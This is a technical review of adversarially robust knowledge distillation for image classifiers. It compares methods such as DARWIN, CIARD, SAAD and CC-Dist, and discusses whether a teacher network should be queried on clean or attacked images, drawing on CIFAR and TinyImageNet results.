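PGD produces a series of images on its way from x to x', and most methods discard all but the last. *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) introduces DARWIN, which queries the teacher on every image in the series. The idea is that the student can learn more about the teacher's boundary between classes from the whole path than from x and x' alone.

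The loss has three parts. The first matches the two networks separately on the original and attacked images:

KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + 4 KL(T(x') ‖ S(x'))

The second adds a term w_i KL(T(x_i) ‖ S(x_i)) for each intermediate image x_i. With n attack steps, the weight is

w_i = ½ · i/n + ½ · |T(x)_y − S(x_i)_y| / M

where M is the largest such difference in the current batch. Images late in the attack therefore count more, as do those on which the student's probability for the correct class is furthest from the teacher's clean one. The clean query thus helps to weight targets that come from perturbed queries.

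For the third part of the loss, DARWIN takes a second image from another class and perturbs it towards the class of the first. It then trains the student so that its output on each perturbed image is closer to the teacher's output on the clean version of that image than to the teacher's output on the other clean image. DARWIN therefore pulls S(x') towards T(x') in one part of the loss and towards T(x) in another. In total, the teacher runs n + 1 times on the first image and once on the second.

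DARWIN's ResNet-18 student was almost as robust as its WideResNet-34 teacher on CIFAR-10, with 52.24% AutoAttack accuracy compared with the teacher's 52.55%. The student's clean accuracy was 84.48%. RSLAD's student had 51.19% AutoAttack accuracy and 83.12% clean accuracy. The comparison did not include AdaAD or AKD, the two main methods that query the teacher on adversarial inputs.

| Parts of the loss | CIFAR-10, clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean / AutoAttack |
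|---|---|---|
| Original and attacked images | 83.09% / 50.66% | 57.34% / 25.32% |
| The same, plus intermediate images | 82.74% / 51.70% | 56.68% / 26.95% |
| The same, plus the second image | 84.68% / 51.21% | 59.23% / 26.18% |
| All three parts | 84.48% / 52.24% | 59.12% / 27.26% |

*In the third row, the second image's part replaces the intermediate images.*

The intermediate images add 1.04 and 1.63 points of AutoAttack accuracy. But the student both trains on these images and receives the teacher's outputs for them, and Dong, Koniusz and colleagues didn't test them with T(x) as the target. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether the gains come from querying the teacher along the path or just from more varied training images.

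The table also does not separate the effect of the clean query from that of the adversarial one, since every row includes both. The first row matches the student's output on each version of the image to the teacher's output on that version. It scored lower than RSLAD, which uses the teacher's clean output for both, by 0.53 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.30 on CIFAR-100. RSLAD also uses a different attack, so this is only weak evidence that a second target adds nothing on its own, but it agrees with Lee and colleagues' result for AdaAD.

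### A different teacher for each input

Robust teachers are less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, so another option is to use two teachers and give each the input it handles better. An earlier method, MTARD, does this by matching the student to a clean-trained teacher on x and to a robust teacher on x'. CIARD, a 2025 method by Lu, Pang and colleagues, in *CIARD*, keeps this division and adds a third term. With C for the clean-trained teacher and R for the robust one, its loss is

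a KL(C(x) ‖ S(x)) + b KL(R(x') ‖ S(x')) − c KL(S(x') ‖ C(x'))

where a, b and c are weights. The clean-trained teacher therefore receives both inputs. The student imitates it on x, but the minus sign pushes the student away from it on x'. Only the attacked images that C misclassifies enter this last term. The robust teacher never receives the original image.

The last term pushes the student away from a wrong answer, but not necessarily toward the right one. Its divergence is greatest when the student puts all its probability on the class to which C gives the lowest probability, and that class may well be wrong too. The robust teacher's term therefore has to push the student toward the correct class.

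CIARD also addresses the falling accuracy that Zhu and colleagues observed, by updating the robust teacher, R. It keeps R fixed for the first 50 of 300 rounds, then trains it on the same attacked images with the correct labels. Unlike PeerAiD's peer, R is trained for robustness before distillation starts. CIARD creates the attacked images by maximizing the disagreement between the student and the clean-trained teacher.

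Lu and colleagues report that a MobileNetV2 student trained with CIARD reaches 89.51% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.43% for ARD and 89.26% for MTARD. Under FGSM, a weak attack with a single gradient step, accuracy is 59.10% for CIARD, 57.03% for ARD and 57.84% for MTARD. Most of the improvement in clean accuracy over ARD therefore came with the second teacher, which MTARD already uses.

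These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the robust teacher's input. Going from ARD to MTARD changes that input from x to x', but it also adds a network that is much better on clean images. Going from MTARD to CIARD changes the attack, the loss and the robust teacher's training, but not that teacher's input. The results suggest that clean targets from an ordinary network may give higher clean accuracy than clean targets from a robust one.

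### Weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

Lee and Chung's sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD) weights each image according to how the teacher responds to its attack. They based the method on their finding that students do badly when few of the attacks made against them transfer to the teacher. To test how much the transferable images matter, they trained a student on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 90 epochs, then on only the 4,839 whose attacks transferred. It reached 44.00% AutoAttack accuracy, close to the 44.42% from continuing with all the images. Continuing with only the other 45,161 gave 43.05%.

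Discarding nine tenths of the data still cost some accuracy, so SAAD weights the images instead. Testing directly whether an attack transfers would require attacking the teacher too, which is expensive. Lee and Chung use the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's attack as a substitute:

w = H(T(x')) = −Σ_i T(x')_i log T(x')_i

An output of (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) has an entropy of 1.01, while (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) has 0.06, so the first image counts about 16 times as much. Entropy is an imperfect substitute. Given one transferable and one non-transferable image, it ranks them correctly 77% of the time.

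The weight multiplies a loss that combines AdaAD's adversarial query with a form of IGDM that compares x' with x instead of x − δ. A variant, SAAD-C, adds a clean term, KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)), with a weight that grows as the entropy falls. SAAD-C comes closest to choosing a query for each image, because the student learns mainly from the perturbed input when the teacher is uncertain under attack, and the clean query gets more weight as the teacher's confidence rises.

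| Dataset | Teacher, AutoAttack | AdaAD with IGDM, clean / AutoAttack | SAAD, clean / AutoAttack | SAAD-C, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.71% | 85.31% / 52.55% | 85.78% / 52.69% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.38% | 85.67% / 44.76% | 83.69% / 50.35% | 86.39% / 49.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 84.75% / 44.94% | 84.27% / 50.34% | 85.54% / 50.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 56.36% / 24.81% | 59.11% / 27.58% | 59.57% / 27.21% |
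| TinyImageNet | 31.30% | 57.15% / 22.52% | 57.16% / 23.42% | 57.33% / 22.69% |

*ResNet-18 students, or a close variant on TinyImageNet.*

SAAD gains more than 5 points with the two CIFAR-10 teachers that had produced poor students, and almost nothing with the one that already worked well. The least robust of the three teachers still gave the most robust student, with or without SAAD. A designer who can choose the teacher gains more from a good choice than from SAAD's weighting.

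Part of the gain comes from weight averaging, which SAAD uses and the baselines in the table do not. When Lee and Chung added it to the baseline with the 63.38% teacher, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 44.76% to 48.18%. That leaves about 2.2 of the 5.6 points for the weighting and SAAD's other change, an approximation of AdaAD's attack that takes less computation.

One of their ablations isolates the second query, but only as a weight. When they computed the entropy from the teacher's output on the original image instead of on x', AutoAttack accuracy fell from 50.34% to 48.11% with the most robust teacher and from 50.35% to 47.85% with the 63.38% teacher. The 47.85% result is slightly below the 48.18% reached without any entropy weighting, so the benefit seems to depend on querying the teacher on x'. However, the weights have no fixed average, so changing their source may also change the overall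 size of the loss.

Lee and Chung also added the weights to RSLAD, which takes its target from a clean query. Accuracy under the C&W attack, another standard test, rose from 42.22% to 50.46%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.83% to 81.74%. So the adversarial query can be useful even when the target comes from the clean query.

When the teacher's confidence in the correct class drops under attack, IAD makes the student rely more on its own output, while SAAD gives more weight to the teacher's output. SAAD has the larger gains, and when Zhu and colleagues reduced the weight of the teacher's clean target on such images, the student became less robust.

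### How often the teacher mislabels the student's attacks

Giving the most weight to uncertain outputs would be a bad idea if those outputs were often wrong. Lee and Chung tested whether they were, using the same two teachers, which have AutoAttack accuracies of 73.71% and 63.38%. For each teacher, they distilled a student with RSLAD on CIFAR-10, attacked the trained student with 10-step PGD, and ran the teacher on the resulting adversarial images. They then ranked the images by the entropy of the teacher's output.

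| Images included | 73.71% teacher | 63.38% teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The 20% with the highest entropy | above 94% | 97.06% |
| The top 40% | 97.06% | 98.50% |
| The top 60% | 97.99% | 99.00% |
| The top 80% | 98.46% | 99.24% |
| All | 98.73% | 99.39% |

*Teacher's accuracy on attacks against the student, using training images.*

An adversarial query gave the wrong class on only about 1 training image in 80 with the first teacher and 1 in 160 with the second. For these two teachers, this contradicts the claim that adversarial queries produce bad labels, at least if "bad" means favouring the wrong class. Distillation takes its targets from training images, so these figures are suitable for judging the targets, but they show little about how the teachers would do on new images.

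The 63.38% teacher misclassified about 305 of the 50,000 attacked images, and about 294 of those were among the 10,000 with the highest entropy. SAAD gives this high-entropy group its largest weights and still improves the student, because the teacher's labels for the other 97% of the group are correct and informative.

The result doesn't extend to every teacher. Attacks on the student rarely transferred to either of these two teachers, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve. The attacks changed the outputs of the teachers that produced the best students much more often, but Lee and Chung did not report the same measurement for those teachers. Zhu and colleagues' less robust teacher also did worse, misclassifying at least about 4,000 training images before the attack, after it, or both. Jung and colleagues measured much lower accuracy for a robust CIFAR-100 teacher, but they used test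 images.

A correct top class doesn't guarantee a good target either, since these two overconfident teachers produced poor students. When Lee and Chung corrected the 63.38% teacher's remaining mistakes by swapping the probabilities of the true class and the wrongly predicted one, SAAD's AutoAttack accuracy fell from 50.35% to 50.07%.

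## Does a robust teacher generalise better on clean inputs?

One argument for the clean query starts from overfitting. It runs as follows:

1. Distillation normally runs the teacher on the same images the teacher learned from.
2. Adversarial training fits attacked training images far better than attacked test images.
3. On clean images, the gap between training and test performance is smaller.
4. The teacher's output on an attacked training image therefore owes more to memorisation than its output on the original does.
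5. So the teacher's clean outputs or features should carry more that holds for unseen images, and make better targets.

The facts in the first three steps hold up fairly well, but the inference from them is much weaker.

Alessandro De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* comes closest to making this argument in print. After an experiment favoured clean teacher features at one of two perturbation limits, De Palma hypothesised in one sentence that these features "may provide a higher-quality representation to learn from", even though the teacher is robust. The paper reports the teachers' accuracy only on test images, for example 78.16% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 41.62% under AutoAttack at 8/255. These figures show how much an attack hurts the teacher on new images, but the generalisation gap can't be calculated without the matching training figures.

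A limited search found no study that measures a robust teacher on clean and attacked versions of both training and test images and uses the result to justify clean queries. The evidence for the argument is therefore indirect.

### How large the two gaps are

Robust overfitting is the main reason to expect a large gap on attacked images. Rice, Wong and Kolter described it in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), and later work on distillation has treated it as a standard problem. Lee and Chung (2026) reported enough to estimate both gaps for distilled students. They used five methods to distil students from each of two robust CIFAR-10 teachers, and reported each student's final accuracy on clean and attacked test images, as well as the difference in accuracy between attacked training images and attacked test images.

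Adding that difference back gives the accuracy on attacked training images, assuming both figures come from the same attack. Lee and Chung did not report accuracy on clean training images, but it should lie between the accuracy on attacked training images and 100%, because an attack very rarely turns a wrong prediction into a correct one.

| Average of five students | Attacked images, training / test | Gap on attacked images | Clean test images | Gap on clean images |
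|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 95.7% / 42.5% | 53.2 points | 84.3% | 11 to 16 points |
| Second teacher | 83.1% / 55.0% | 28.1 points | 85.1% | at most 15 points |

With the first teacher, the gap on attacked images is more than three times the gap on clean ones. With the second, it is at least nearly twice as large. These gaps were measured on students, but the students are robust image classifiers of the kind that could serve as teachers, so the pattern probably holds for many teachers too.

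### Why robustness takes more data

There is also a theoretical reason for the difference. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and d coordinates:

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is an unknown pattern, g is random Gaussian noise, and σ sets the noise strength. When σ is a small enough multiple of d^{1/4}, a single labelled example is enough to classify new clean examples with high accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, at a suitable noise level of this order, every learning method needs at least a constant times ε²√d / log d examples to classify robustly.

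A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the learner averages yx over its n training examples. The average is

w = θ + (σ/√n)g'

where g' is fresh Gaussian noise. The learner then predicts the sign of w·x. On a clean example, the errors in w mostly cancel out across the coordinates. An attacker can instead move every coordinate by ε in the direction that hurts most, which lowers the correct score y(w·x) by

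ε Σ_i |w_i|

Errors in w never cancel in this sum because each one enters with its absolute value, so the attacker can exploit every coordinate where the learner has fitted noise.

With d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, the approximate accuracies on new examples are:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.9% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | above 99.9% | 57% |
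| 10 | above 99.9% | 99.6% |

The learner with one training example also classifies that example correctly under attack. Its gap on attacked inputs is therefore almost 100 points, while its gap on clean inputs is close to zero. This is an extreme version of the pattern in the student networks.

The same model also shows a flaw in the argument. The attack lowers the score for the correct label by ε Σ_i |w_i| on every example, whether or not the learner has seen it before, so anyone who knows the label and either the clean or the attacked score can work out the other. Neither score therefore carries more information about unseen examples than the other, even though the two accuracy gaps are very different. Both scores depend on the same w, which contains the memorised noise.

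A real network isn't linear over its whole input space, and an attack changes its output by different amounts on different images. Its clean outputs could therefore contain less memorised material than its adversarial outputs, but a difference between two accuracy gaps doesn't show that they do.

### The attack targets the student

The large gap on attacked images was measured by attacking the network itself, but in distillation the teacher normally receives images made to attack the student. Lee and Chung (2025) tested two teachers on the student's attacked training images, and both still classified about 99% of them correctly. A gap measured with direct attacks may therefore greatly overstate how badly the teacher generalises on the inputs it receives during distillation.

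Jung and colleagues' results for a robust CIFAR-100 teacher give a rough idea of the size of this effect. On test images, the teacher's accuracy fell by about 18 points under attacks against its student and by about 33 under attacks against the teacher itself. If the teacher classifies nearly all training images correctly with or without these attacks, the student's attacks widen its generalisation gap by only about half as much as direct attacks do. Jung and colleagues did not publish the training accuracies that would confirm this.

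It is also unclear which of the two inputs the teacher is likely to have memorised more. Standard adversarial training uses only attacked images, so the teacher never trains on the unmodified original. It doesn't train on the student's particular attacked images either. Both inputs are new to the teacher but close to ones it has fitted. The original is at the centre of the box of allowed changes, while the student's x' is usually near the edge, in a direction the teacher's own training may not have covered. That could make T(x') less reliable, but also less memorised.

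### Accuracy and the quality of a target

In several experiments, the teachers with the best clean test accuracy did not tend to produce the best students when queried on clean inputs. This is evidence against the argument's assumption that good generalisation on clean images is a sign of good clean targets.

The clearest case is a teacher with ordinary training. Such networks usually have the best clean accuracy of all. De Palma used one to supply clean features to a certified student on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

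| Source of clean features | Student's clean accuracy | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Teacher with ordinary training | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| No teacher | 79.51% | 63.50% |

Both teachers raised the student's clean accuracy by about 2 points. But compared with no teacher, the ordinary teacher lowered certified accuracy by almost a point, while the robust teacher raised it by 1.1 points. The robust teacher's clean features were valuable because of something that accuracy on clean images doesn't measure.

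Higher accuracy on both clean and adversarial test images does not guarantee better clean features either. On TinyImageNet, De Palma compared a teacher with the student's own seven-layer architecture and a PreActResNet-18. The PreActResNet-18 had higher clean accuracy (50.90% against 47.18%) and higher accuracy under 40-step PGD (39.98% against 36.07%). Its student was worse on both reported measures, with 43.03% clean and 26.09% certified accuracy, compared with 44.08% and 27.40%. The PreActResNet-18 had trained for fewer epochs, and its features may suit a different architecture less well.

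A teacher can also have a small gap without having learned all the useful features. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that adversarial training discourages a network from learning some of them. In their model, each class has two features, either of which is enough to identify it, and an image may show one or both. If a network has already learned the first feature, learning the second always lowers its error on clean images, because it can then recognise those that show only the second.

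Learning the second feature can increase the network's error under attack. The network has not yet made this feature robust, so an attacker can exploit it on every image that contains it, including those the network could already classify from the first feature. Zhou and Pei give an example in which 60% of images show both features and 20% show each feature alone. With their values for the other quantities, learning the second feature reduces the clean training error from 0.20 to zero but raises the robust training error from about 0.58 to 0.73. Adversarial training therefore does not favour learning it.

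They chose these values to illustrate the effect, and the model leaves out memorisation of noise, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But it does point to a problem with measuring quality by the gap between training and test accuracy. A feature the teacher never learned lowers both accuracies, so the gap can stay small while the clean features remain incomplete.

### Clean features and clean outputs

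De Palma's hypothesis concerns features, and there is good evidence that clean features transfer more robustness than clean outputs. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, train a student on original images only. Their loss combines the ordinary classification loss with a term that aligns the student's last-layer features with the teacher's, using the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. They compared this with matching softened outputs on the same images, using ResNet-50 students on CIFAR-10 and an attack that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 1.0:

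| Teacher | What the student matches | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | Outputs | 80.12% | 20.89% |
| VGG11 | Features | 78.53% | 47.24% |
| ResNet-18 | Outputs | 83.72% | 2.83% |
| ResNet-18 | Features | 80.80% | 46.18% |
| None (adversarial training) | – | 82.97% | 48.49% |

Matching features brought the student within about 2 points of adversarial training, although the student was never attacked during training. Vaishnavi and colleagues expected matching outputs to work less well because an accurate teacher's outputs on its training images closely resemble the correct labels. The results fit this explanation, since the ResNet-18 teacher was more accurate than the VGG11 on clean test images (82.38% against 78.3%), but its outputs transferred far less robustness.

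They also found a measurement problem. A student trained to match outputs at a temperature of 30 seemed fairly robust when they attacked it at a temperature of 1, but much less so at 30, because the gradients that the attack needs had almost vanished at the lower temperature. Goldblum and colleagues had also used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10, so their best results for clean-only distillation may be too high.

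None of this favours clean features over adversarial ones. Vaishnavi and colleagues used clean images to avoid the computation needed to generate attacks, and their students trained about 58 times faster than with standard adversarial training, not counting the time to train the teacher. They did not test the teacher's features on attacked images.

Their method also depends on whether the student can reproduce the teacher's clean features. With a ResNet-50 teacher, a ResNet-50 student reached 47.54% accuracy under attack, a ResNet-18 reached 40.56% and a VGG11 only 23.74%. A VGG11 can be much more robust than that, since the one they used as a teacher had 47.67% accuracy under a similar attack.

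### Clean targets can be memorised too

How long a robust teacher trains seems to affect its outputs on clean inputs, which suggests that these outputs can overfit too. In Seguin and colleagues' experiment with teachers trained for different lengths of time, the longest-trained teacher's clean outputs were confident on training images but not on test images. Melis and colleagues provide a second test with certified students on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They compared teachers trained for 30 and 240 epochs, using either ordinary PGD training or EDAC, a variant meant to improve generalisation on attacked images. AD-CERT and CC-Dist both query the teacher on clean images only.

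| Teacher's training | Teacher, clean / AutoAttack | AD-CERT student, clean / certified | CC-Dist student, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 30 epochs | 76.14% / 42.55% | 53.90% / 35.61% | 54.44% / 34.81% |
| PGD, 240 epochs | 78.71% / 35.93% | 53.17% / 35.21% | 52.35% / 33.75% |
| EDAC, 30 epochs | 73.55% / 41.99% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 54.33% / 34.68% |
| EDAC, 240 epochs | 78.95% / 42.48% | 53.49% / 35.60% | 54.32% / 34.55% |

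The PGD teacher with the longer schedule seems to have robustly overfit. It was 2.6 points better on clean test images than the shorter-schedule teacher, but 6.6 points worse under AutoAttack. Both students did worse on clean and certified accuracy, although by the argument a clean query should avoid the damage from overfitting, or even benefit from the teacher's better clean accuracy.

With EDAC, the longer schedule did not reduce the teacher's robustness, and the students hardly changed. This suggests that overfitting caused the harm, rather than longer training itself. The effects are small, at 0.40 points of certified accuracy for AD-CERT and 1.06 for CC-Dist, while results with different random seeds varied by about 0.15 and 0.32 points. The two schedules also used different optimisers. Still, overfitting on attacked images seems to have degraded the clean targets as well.

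Lee and Chung (2026) found a similar pattern when they distilled a network into another of the same kind. The student overfitted much less than with standard adversarial training when the teacher came from the epoch with the best robust test accuracy, but its overfitting got worse when the teacher came from the last epoch, after the teacher had overfitted. In their theory, they analyse a loss with clean targets. If this experiment also used clean targets, the teacher's overfitting passed to the student through the teacher's outputs on clean images.

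### Confidence the student cannot match

Clean targets can cause harm even when the teacher does not memorise. In Lee and Chung's theory, a teacher that generalises well can still produce a student that fails.

The theory starts from training images that some networks cannot learn robustly. To find them, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and used the checkpoint from each network's most robust epoch. For ResNet-18, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and all 60 correctly classified another 21,899. Larger networks have fewer of these "unlearnable" images, so the cause is what an architecture can represent and not just bad labels.

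Lee and Chung then model the problem with two classes. Each image consists of several patches, one containing a robust signal and the others random noise. In most images the signal is a feature u that the student can learn, but in a few it is a feature v that the student cannot represent. The "good" teacher can't use v either, so it gives both classes a probability of one half on those images. The "bad" teacher can use v and is confident in the correct class. They call it bad only because it doesn't suit this student. Both teachers are robust, and neither relies on noise.

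The gradient is again the student's probability minus the teacher's. On an image with feature v, the student starts by giving the correct class a probability of about 0.5. The good teacher's target is also 0.5, so the gradient is close to zero. The bad teacher's target is close to 1, so the gradient is about −0.5. Training then has to raise the student's score, but because the student has no access to v, it can only do this by fitting the random noise in that image.

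Once the student responds strongly to that noise pattern, an attacker can add it to any new image and overpower the signal u, even though the student has learned u correctly. Lee and Chung prove that the student's robust error on new images containing u goes to zero with the good teacher, but is at least about one half with the bad teacher. A handful of unlearnable images is enough to cause the higher error, since the proof allows their number to stay constant as the training set grows.

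The proof covers a two-layer network that can't detect v at all, and it makes strong assumptions about the dimension of the data and the strength of the signal. It also doesn't compare the two queries, because the teacher always receives the original image. But it is a counterexample to the last step of the generalisation argument. The bad teacher's confidence on clean images comes from a real feature that also holds for unseen images, but it harms a student that can't represent that feature.

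Lee and Chung then tested the prediction on real images. They built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust test accuracy fell sharply for standard adversarial training and for students of a confident teacher, but it stayed stable for students of an uncertain teacher, even at 20%. Those students also never reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, which is consistent with the idea that they did not fit the unlearnable ones.

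### The entropy criterion

These results led Lee and Chung to a rule for choosing a teacher. It takes one adversarially trained reference network and three steps:

1. Collect the training images that the reference network misclassifies under attack at its most robust epoch.
2. Run each candidate teacher on these images under a 10-step PGD attack.
3. Choose the teacher whose outputs have the highest average entropy.

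Across a wide range of public robust models, the student's final robust accuracy correlated strongly and positively with this entropy, and negatively with the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy.

The two teachers behind the gap estimates above are extreme examples. The first had an average entropy of 0.059 on these images, about what a teacher has when it gives one class 99%. The second had 1.882, not far below the maximum of 2.303 for ten equally likely classes. Three of the five distillation methods show how the choice of teacher compares with the choice of query:

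| Method | Target | Low-entropy teacher: gap / fall from peak | High-entropy teacher: gap / fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | T(x) | 53.38 / 8.04 | 22.26 / 0.40 |
| RSLAD | T(x) | 57.09 / 7.42 | 28.40 / 0.31 |
| AdaAD | T(x') | 53.04 / 8.03 | 30.56 / 0.50 |

*In percentage points. The gap is between attacked training images and attacked test images at the end of training. The fall is the loss of robust test accuracy since its peak.*

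Changing the teacher affected overfitting far more than changing the method. With the low-entropy teacher, ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD all overfitted about equally. With the high-entropy teacher, none of them lost more than half a point from its peak, although ARD had a smaller gap than AdaAD. If clean targets generalised much better, ARD and RSLAD, which use them, should overfit clearly less than AdaAD. However, the methods also use different attacks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the query.

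The low-entropy teacher also fits the generalisation argument poorly. It is a very large WideResNet trained on both real and generated images. In the Gaussian model, extra data reduces a large robust generalisation gap, so this teacher probably generalises better than most, but it still produced much worse students. The high-entropy teacher was trained with LTD, which Zhou and Pei describe as replacing the correct labels with the softened predictions of an ordinarily trained network. It was therefore never trained to be completely certain, which may explain why it stayed uncertain on difficult images.

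The criterion is imperfect evidence about clean queries, because the theory concerns the teacher's confidence on original images, but Lee and Chung measured entropy on attacked ones. A teacher could be uncertain under attack but confident on clean images, and the criterion would then miss the trouble that the theory predicts for clean queries. This doesn't seem to have happened with the high-entropy teacher, because the ARD and RSLAD students learned from its clean outputs and hardly overfitted. For other teachers, a designer who plans to use clean queries should also measure entropy on clean images.

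### A direct test

An experiment with images the teacher has never seen could separate memorisation from other differences between clean and adversarial queries. One could split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into halves A and B and adversarially train a teacher on A alone. Four students of the same architecture would then learn from this teacher, one for each combination of half (A or B) and query (clean or adversarial). All four would face the same attack and use the same loss, apart from the teacher's input.

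Let R be a student's AutoAttack accuracy on the ordinary test set. The quantity of interest is

[R(A, clean) − R(A, adversarial)] − [R(B, clean) − R(B, adversarial)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the clean query on images the teacher trained on, and the second is the same advantage on images it had not seen. The teacher can have memorised only the images in A, so if the generalisation argument is right, the result should be positive. If clean queries are better by the same amount on both halves, their advantage must come from something else, such as the larger margin between classes on clean images. If they are no better on A, the argument fails for that teacher.

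The differences may well be under a point, so the experiment would need several random seeds. Swapping the two halves would remove any effect of the split. Repeating the experiment with the teacher's best and last checkpoints would show whether overfitting makes the clean query more useful. A teacher trained on half the data will probably overfit more than usual, which makes an effect easier to detect but exaggerates its size.

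The same split could be used to measure the teacher directly. One would run the teacher on both halves, with original images and with images attacked against a student, and record the accuracy, loss and entropy of its outputs. One could also train a linear classifier on the teacher's features for A and test it on B, once with clean images and once with attacked ones. This would measure how much of the information in each set of features holds for unseen images, which is what De Palma's hypothesis is about.

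## Experiments that change only the teacher's input

De Palma, and separately Melis and colleagues, ran a simpler experiment in 2026. They trained a student twice with the same teacher and loss, changing only whether the teacher ran on the original image or the attacked one. The clean query did better in most comparisons, but only Melis and colleagues found differences clearly larger than the variation between training runs. Both experiments come from certified training, which aims for robustness that a verifier can prove. That goal may itself favour clean queries, as explained below.

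### Training for provable robustness

A verifier tries to prove that no image in the box around x changes the network's answer. It rarely succeeds with networks that had only adversarial training. De Palma's CIFAR-10 teachers had 73.26% AutoAttack accuracy at 2/255 and 41.62% at 8/255, but the verifier proved robustness for only 1.2% and 0.0% of the first 500 test images, respectively, with up to 600 seconds per image.

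Certified training makes proofs easier by putting bounds on the network's behaviour into the loss. The usual bounds come from IBP, which keeps a range for every value in the network. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and biases b have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have

μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. Between these layers, the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, and IBP applies it to both ends of each range. At the last layer, IBP gives a number m_i for each wrong class i, which is a guaranteed minimum for the correct logit minus logit i. If every m_i is positive, the network is provably robust on that image. The training loss is the cross-entropy for these minimums:

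L_IBP = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(−m_i))

The ranges take little computation, but they can be far too wide. Suppose an input value lies between −1 and 1 and two hidden values both equal it. Their difference is always zero, but IBP passes on only their ranges, so it gives a range of −2 to 2 for the difference. Training on L_IBP pushes the network towards weights that keep such errors small, which lowers accuracy. De Palma lists 68.06% clean and 56.18% certified accuracy for pure IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Tighter bounds exist, but networks trained on them usually do worse, apparently because the loss is harder to optimise.

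Newer methods therefore mix the bounds with an attack. MTL-IBP averages two losses, (1 − α) times the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus α times L_IBP. CC-IBP averages the margins first and then computes one cross-entropy from them:

(1 − α)[z_y(x') − z_i(x')] + α m_i

The weight α is 0.01 at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so the bounds matter much more at the larger limit. In De Palma's runs, CC-IBP reached 79.51% clean and 63.50% certified accuracy at 2/255, far better than IBP alone.

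After training, a slower verifier with tighter bounds measures certified accuracy, splitting hard cases into smaller ones until it finds a proof or runs out of time. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while AutoAttack accuracy is an upper bound.

### Where the teacher enters the loss

CC-Dist, De Palma's method, adds a feature-matching term to CC-IBP. For each feature i, it builds a range from the student's value on the attacked image and the student's IBP bounds, written h_low and h_high:

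l_i = (1 − α) h_S(x')_i + α h_low,i and u_i = (1 − α) h_S(x')_i + α h_high,i

The loss penalises whichever end of the range is further from the teacher's clean feature:

L_CC-IBP + β Σ_i max{ (l_i − h_T(x)_i)², (u_i − h_T(x)_i)² }

De Palma sets β to 5 divided by the number of features. Suppose a student's feature is 0.6 on the attacked image, its IBP range is 0.2 to 1.4, and the teacher's clean value is 0.5. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 1.0, and the penalty is (1.0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. With α = 0.01, the range shrinks to 0.596 to 0.608, so the penalty is nearly the squared distance between h_S(x') and h_T(x).

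AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, matches outputs instead and does not use the teacher in the bounds. Its loss mixes KL(T(x) ‖ S(x')) with L_IBP. This is the MTL-IBP loss with the teacher's output on the clean image replacing the correct label on attacked images, so the label is used only in L_IBP. In CC-Dist, the student still learns the correct label on attacked images, and the teacher only supplies an additional target. One would therefore expect the teacher's input to matter more in AD-CERT.

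There is also reason to expect certified training to favour the clean query. To prove robustness, the verifier must show that the correct class keeps the highest score throughout the box, which is easier if the student's output hardly changes there. A clean query trains the student to keep its output nearly constant within the box, whereas an adversarial query trains it to copy the teacher's changes there, which can conflict with the IBP term.

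### CC-Dist with clean and adversarial features

De Palma's test replaces h_T(x) with h_T(x') in the CC-Dist loss, where x' is the attack on the student. Each version had a single run at each limit:

| Limit | Accuracy | Clean features | Adversarial features | Clean minus adversarial | Margin for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 81.55% | 81.39% | +0.16 | 0.52 |
| 2/255 | AutoAttack | 70.71% | 70.16% | +0.55 | 0.59 |
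| 2/255 | Certified | 64.60% | 64.15% | +0.45 | 0.83 |
| 8/255 | Standard | 55.13% | 55.64% | −0.51 | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | AutoAttack | 36.80% | 36.84% | −0.04 | 1.21 |
| 8/255 | Certified | 35.52% | 35.04% | +0.48 | 1.73 |

*Differences and margins in percentage points.*

The last column estimates the 95% margin for a difference between two single runs. It is based on another of De Palma's experiments, which ran the clean-feature version six times and reported 95% confidence intervals for the averages. Certified accuracy at 2/255, for instance, was 64.43 ± 0.24%. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the average of six has a standard deviation of s/√6, and the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2. The margin for a difference is therefore √12, or about 3.5, times the published one, which gives 0.83 percentage points in this case. This assumes that the adversarial-feature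 version varies as much as the clean one.

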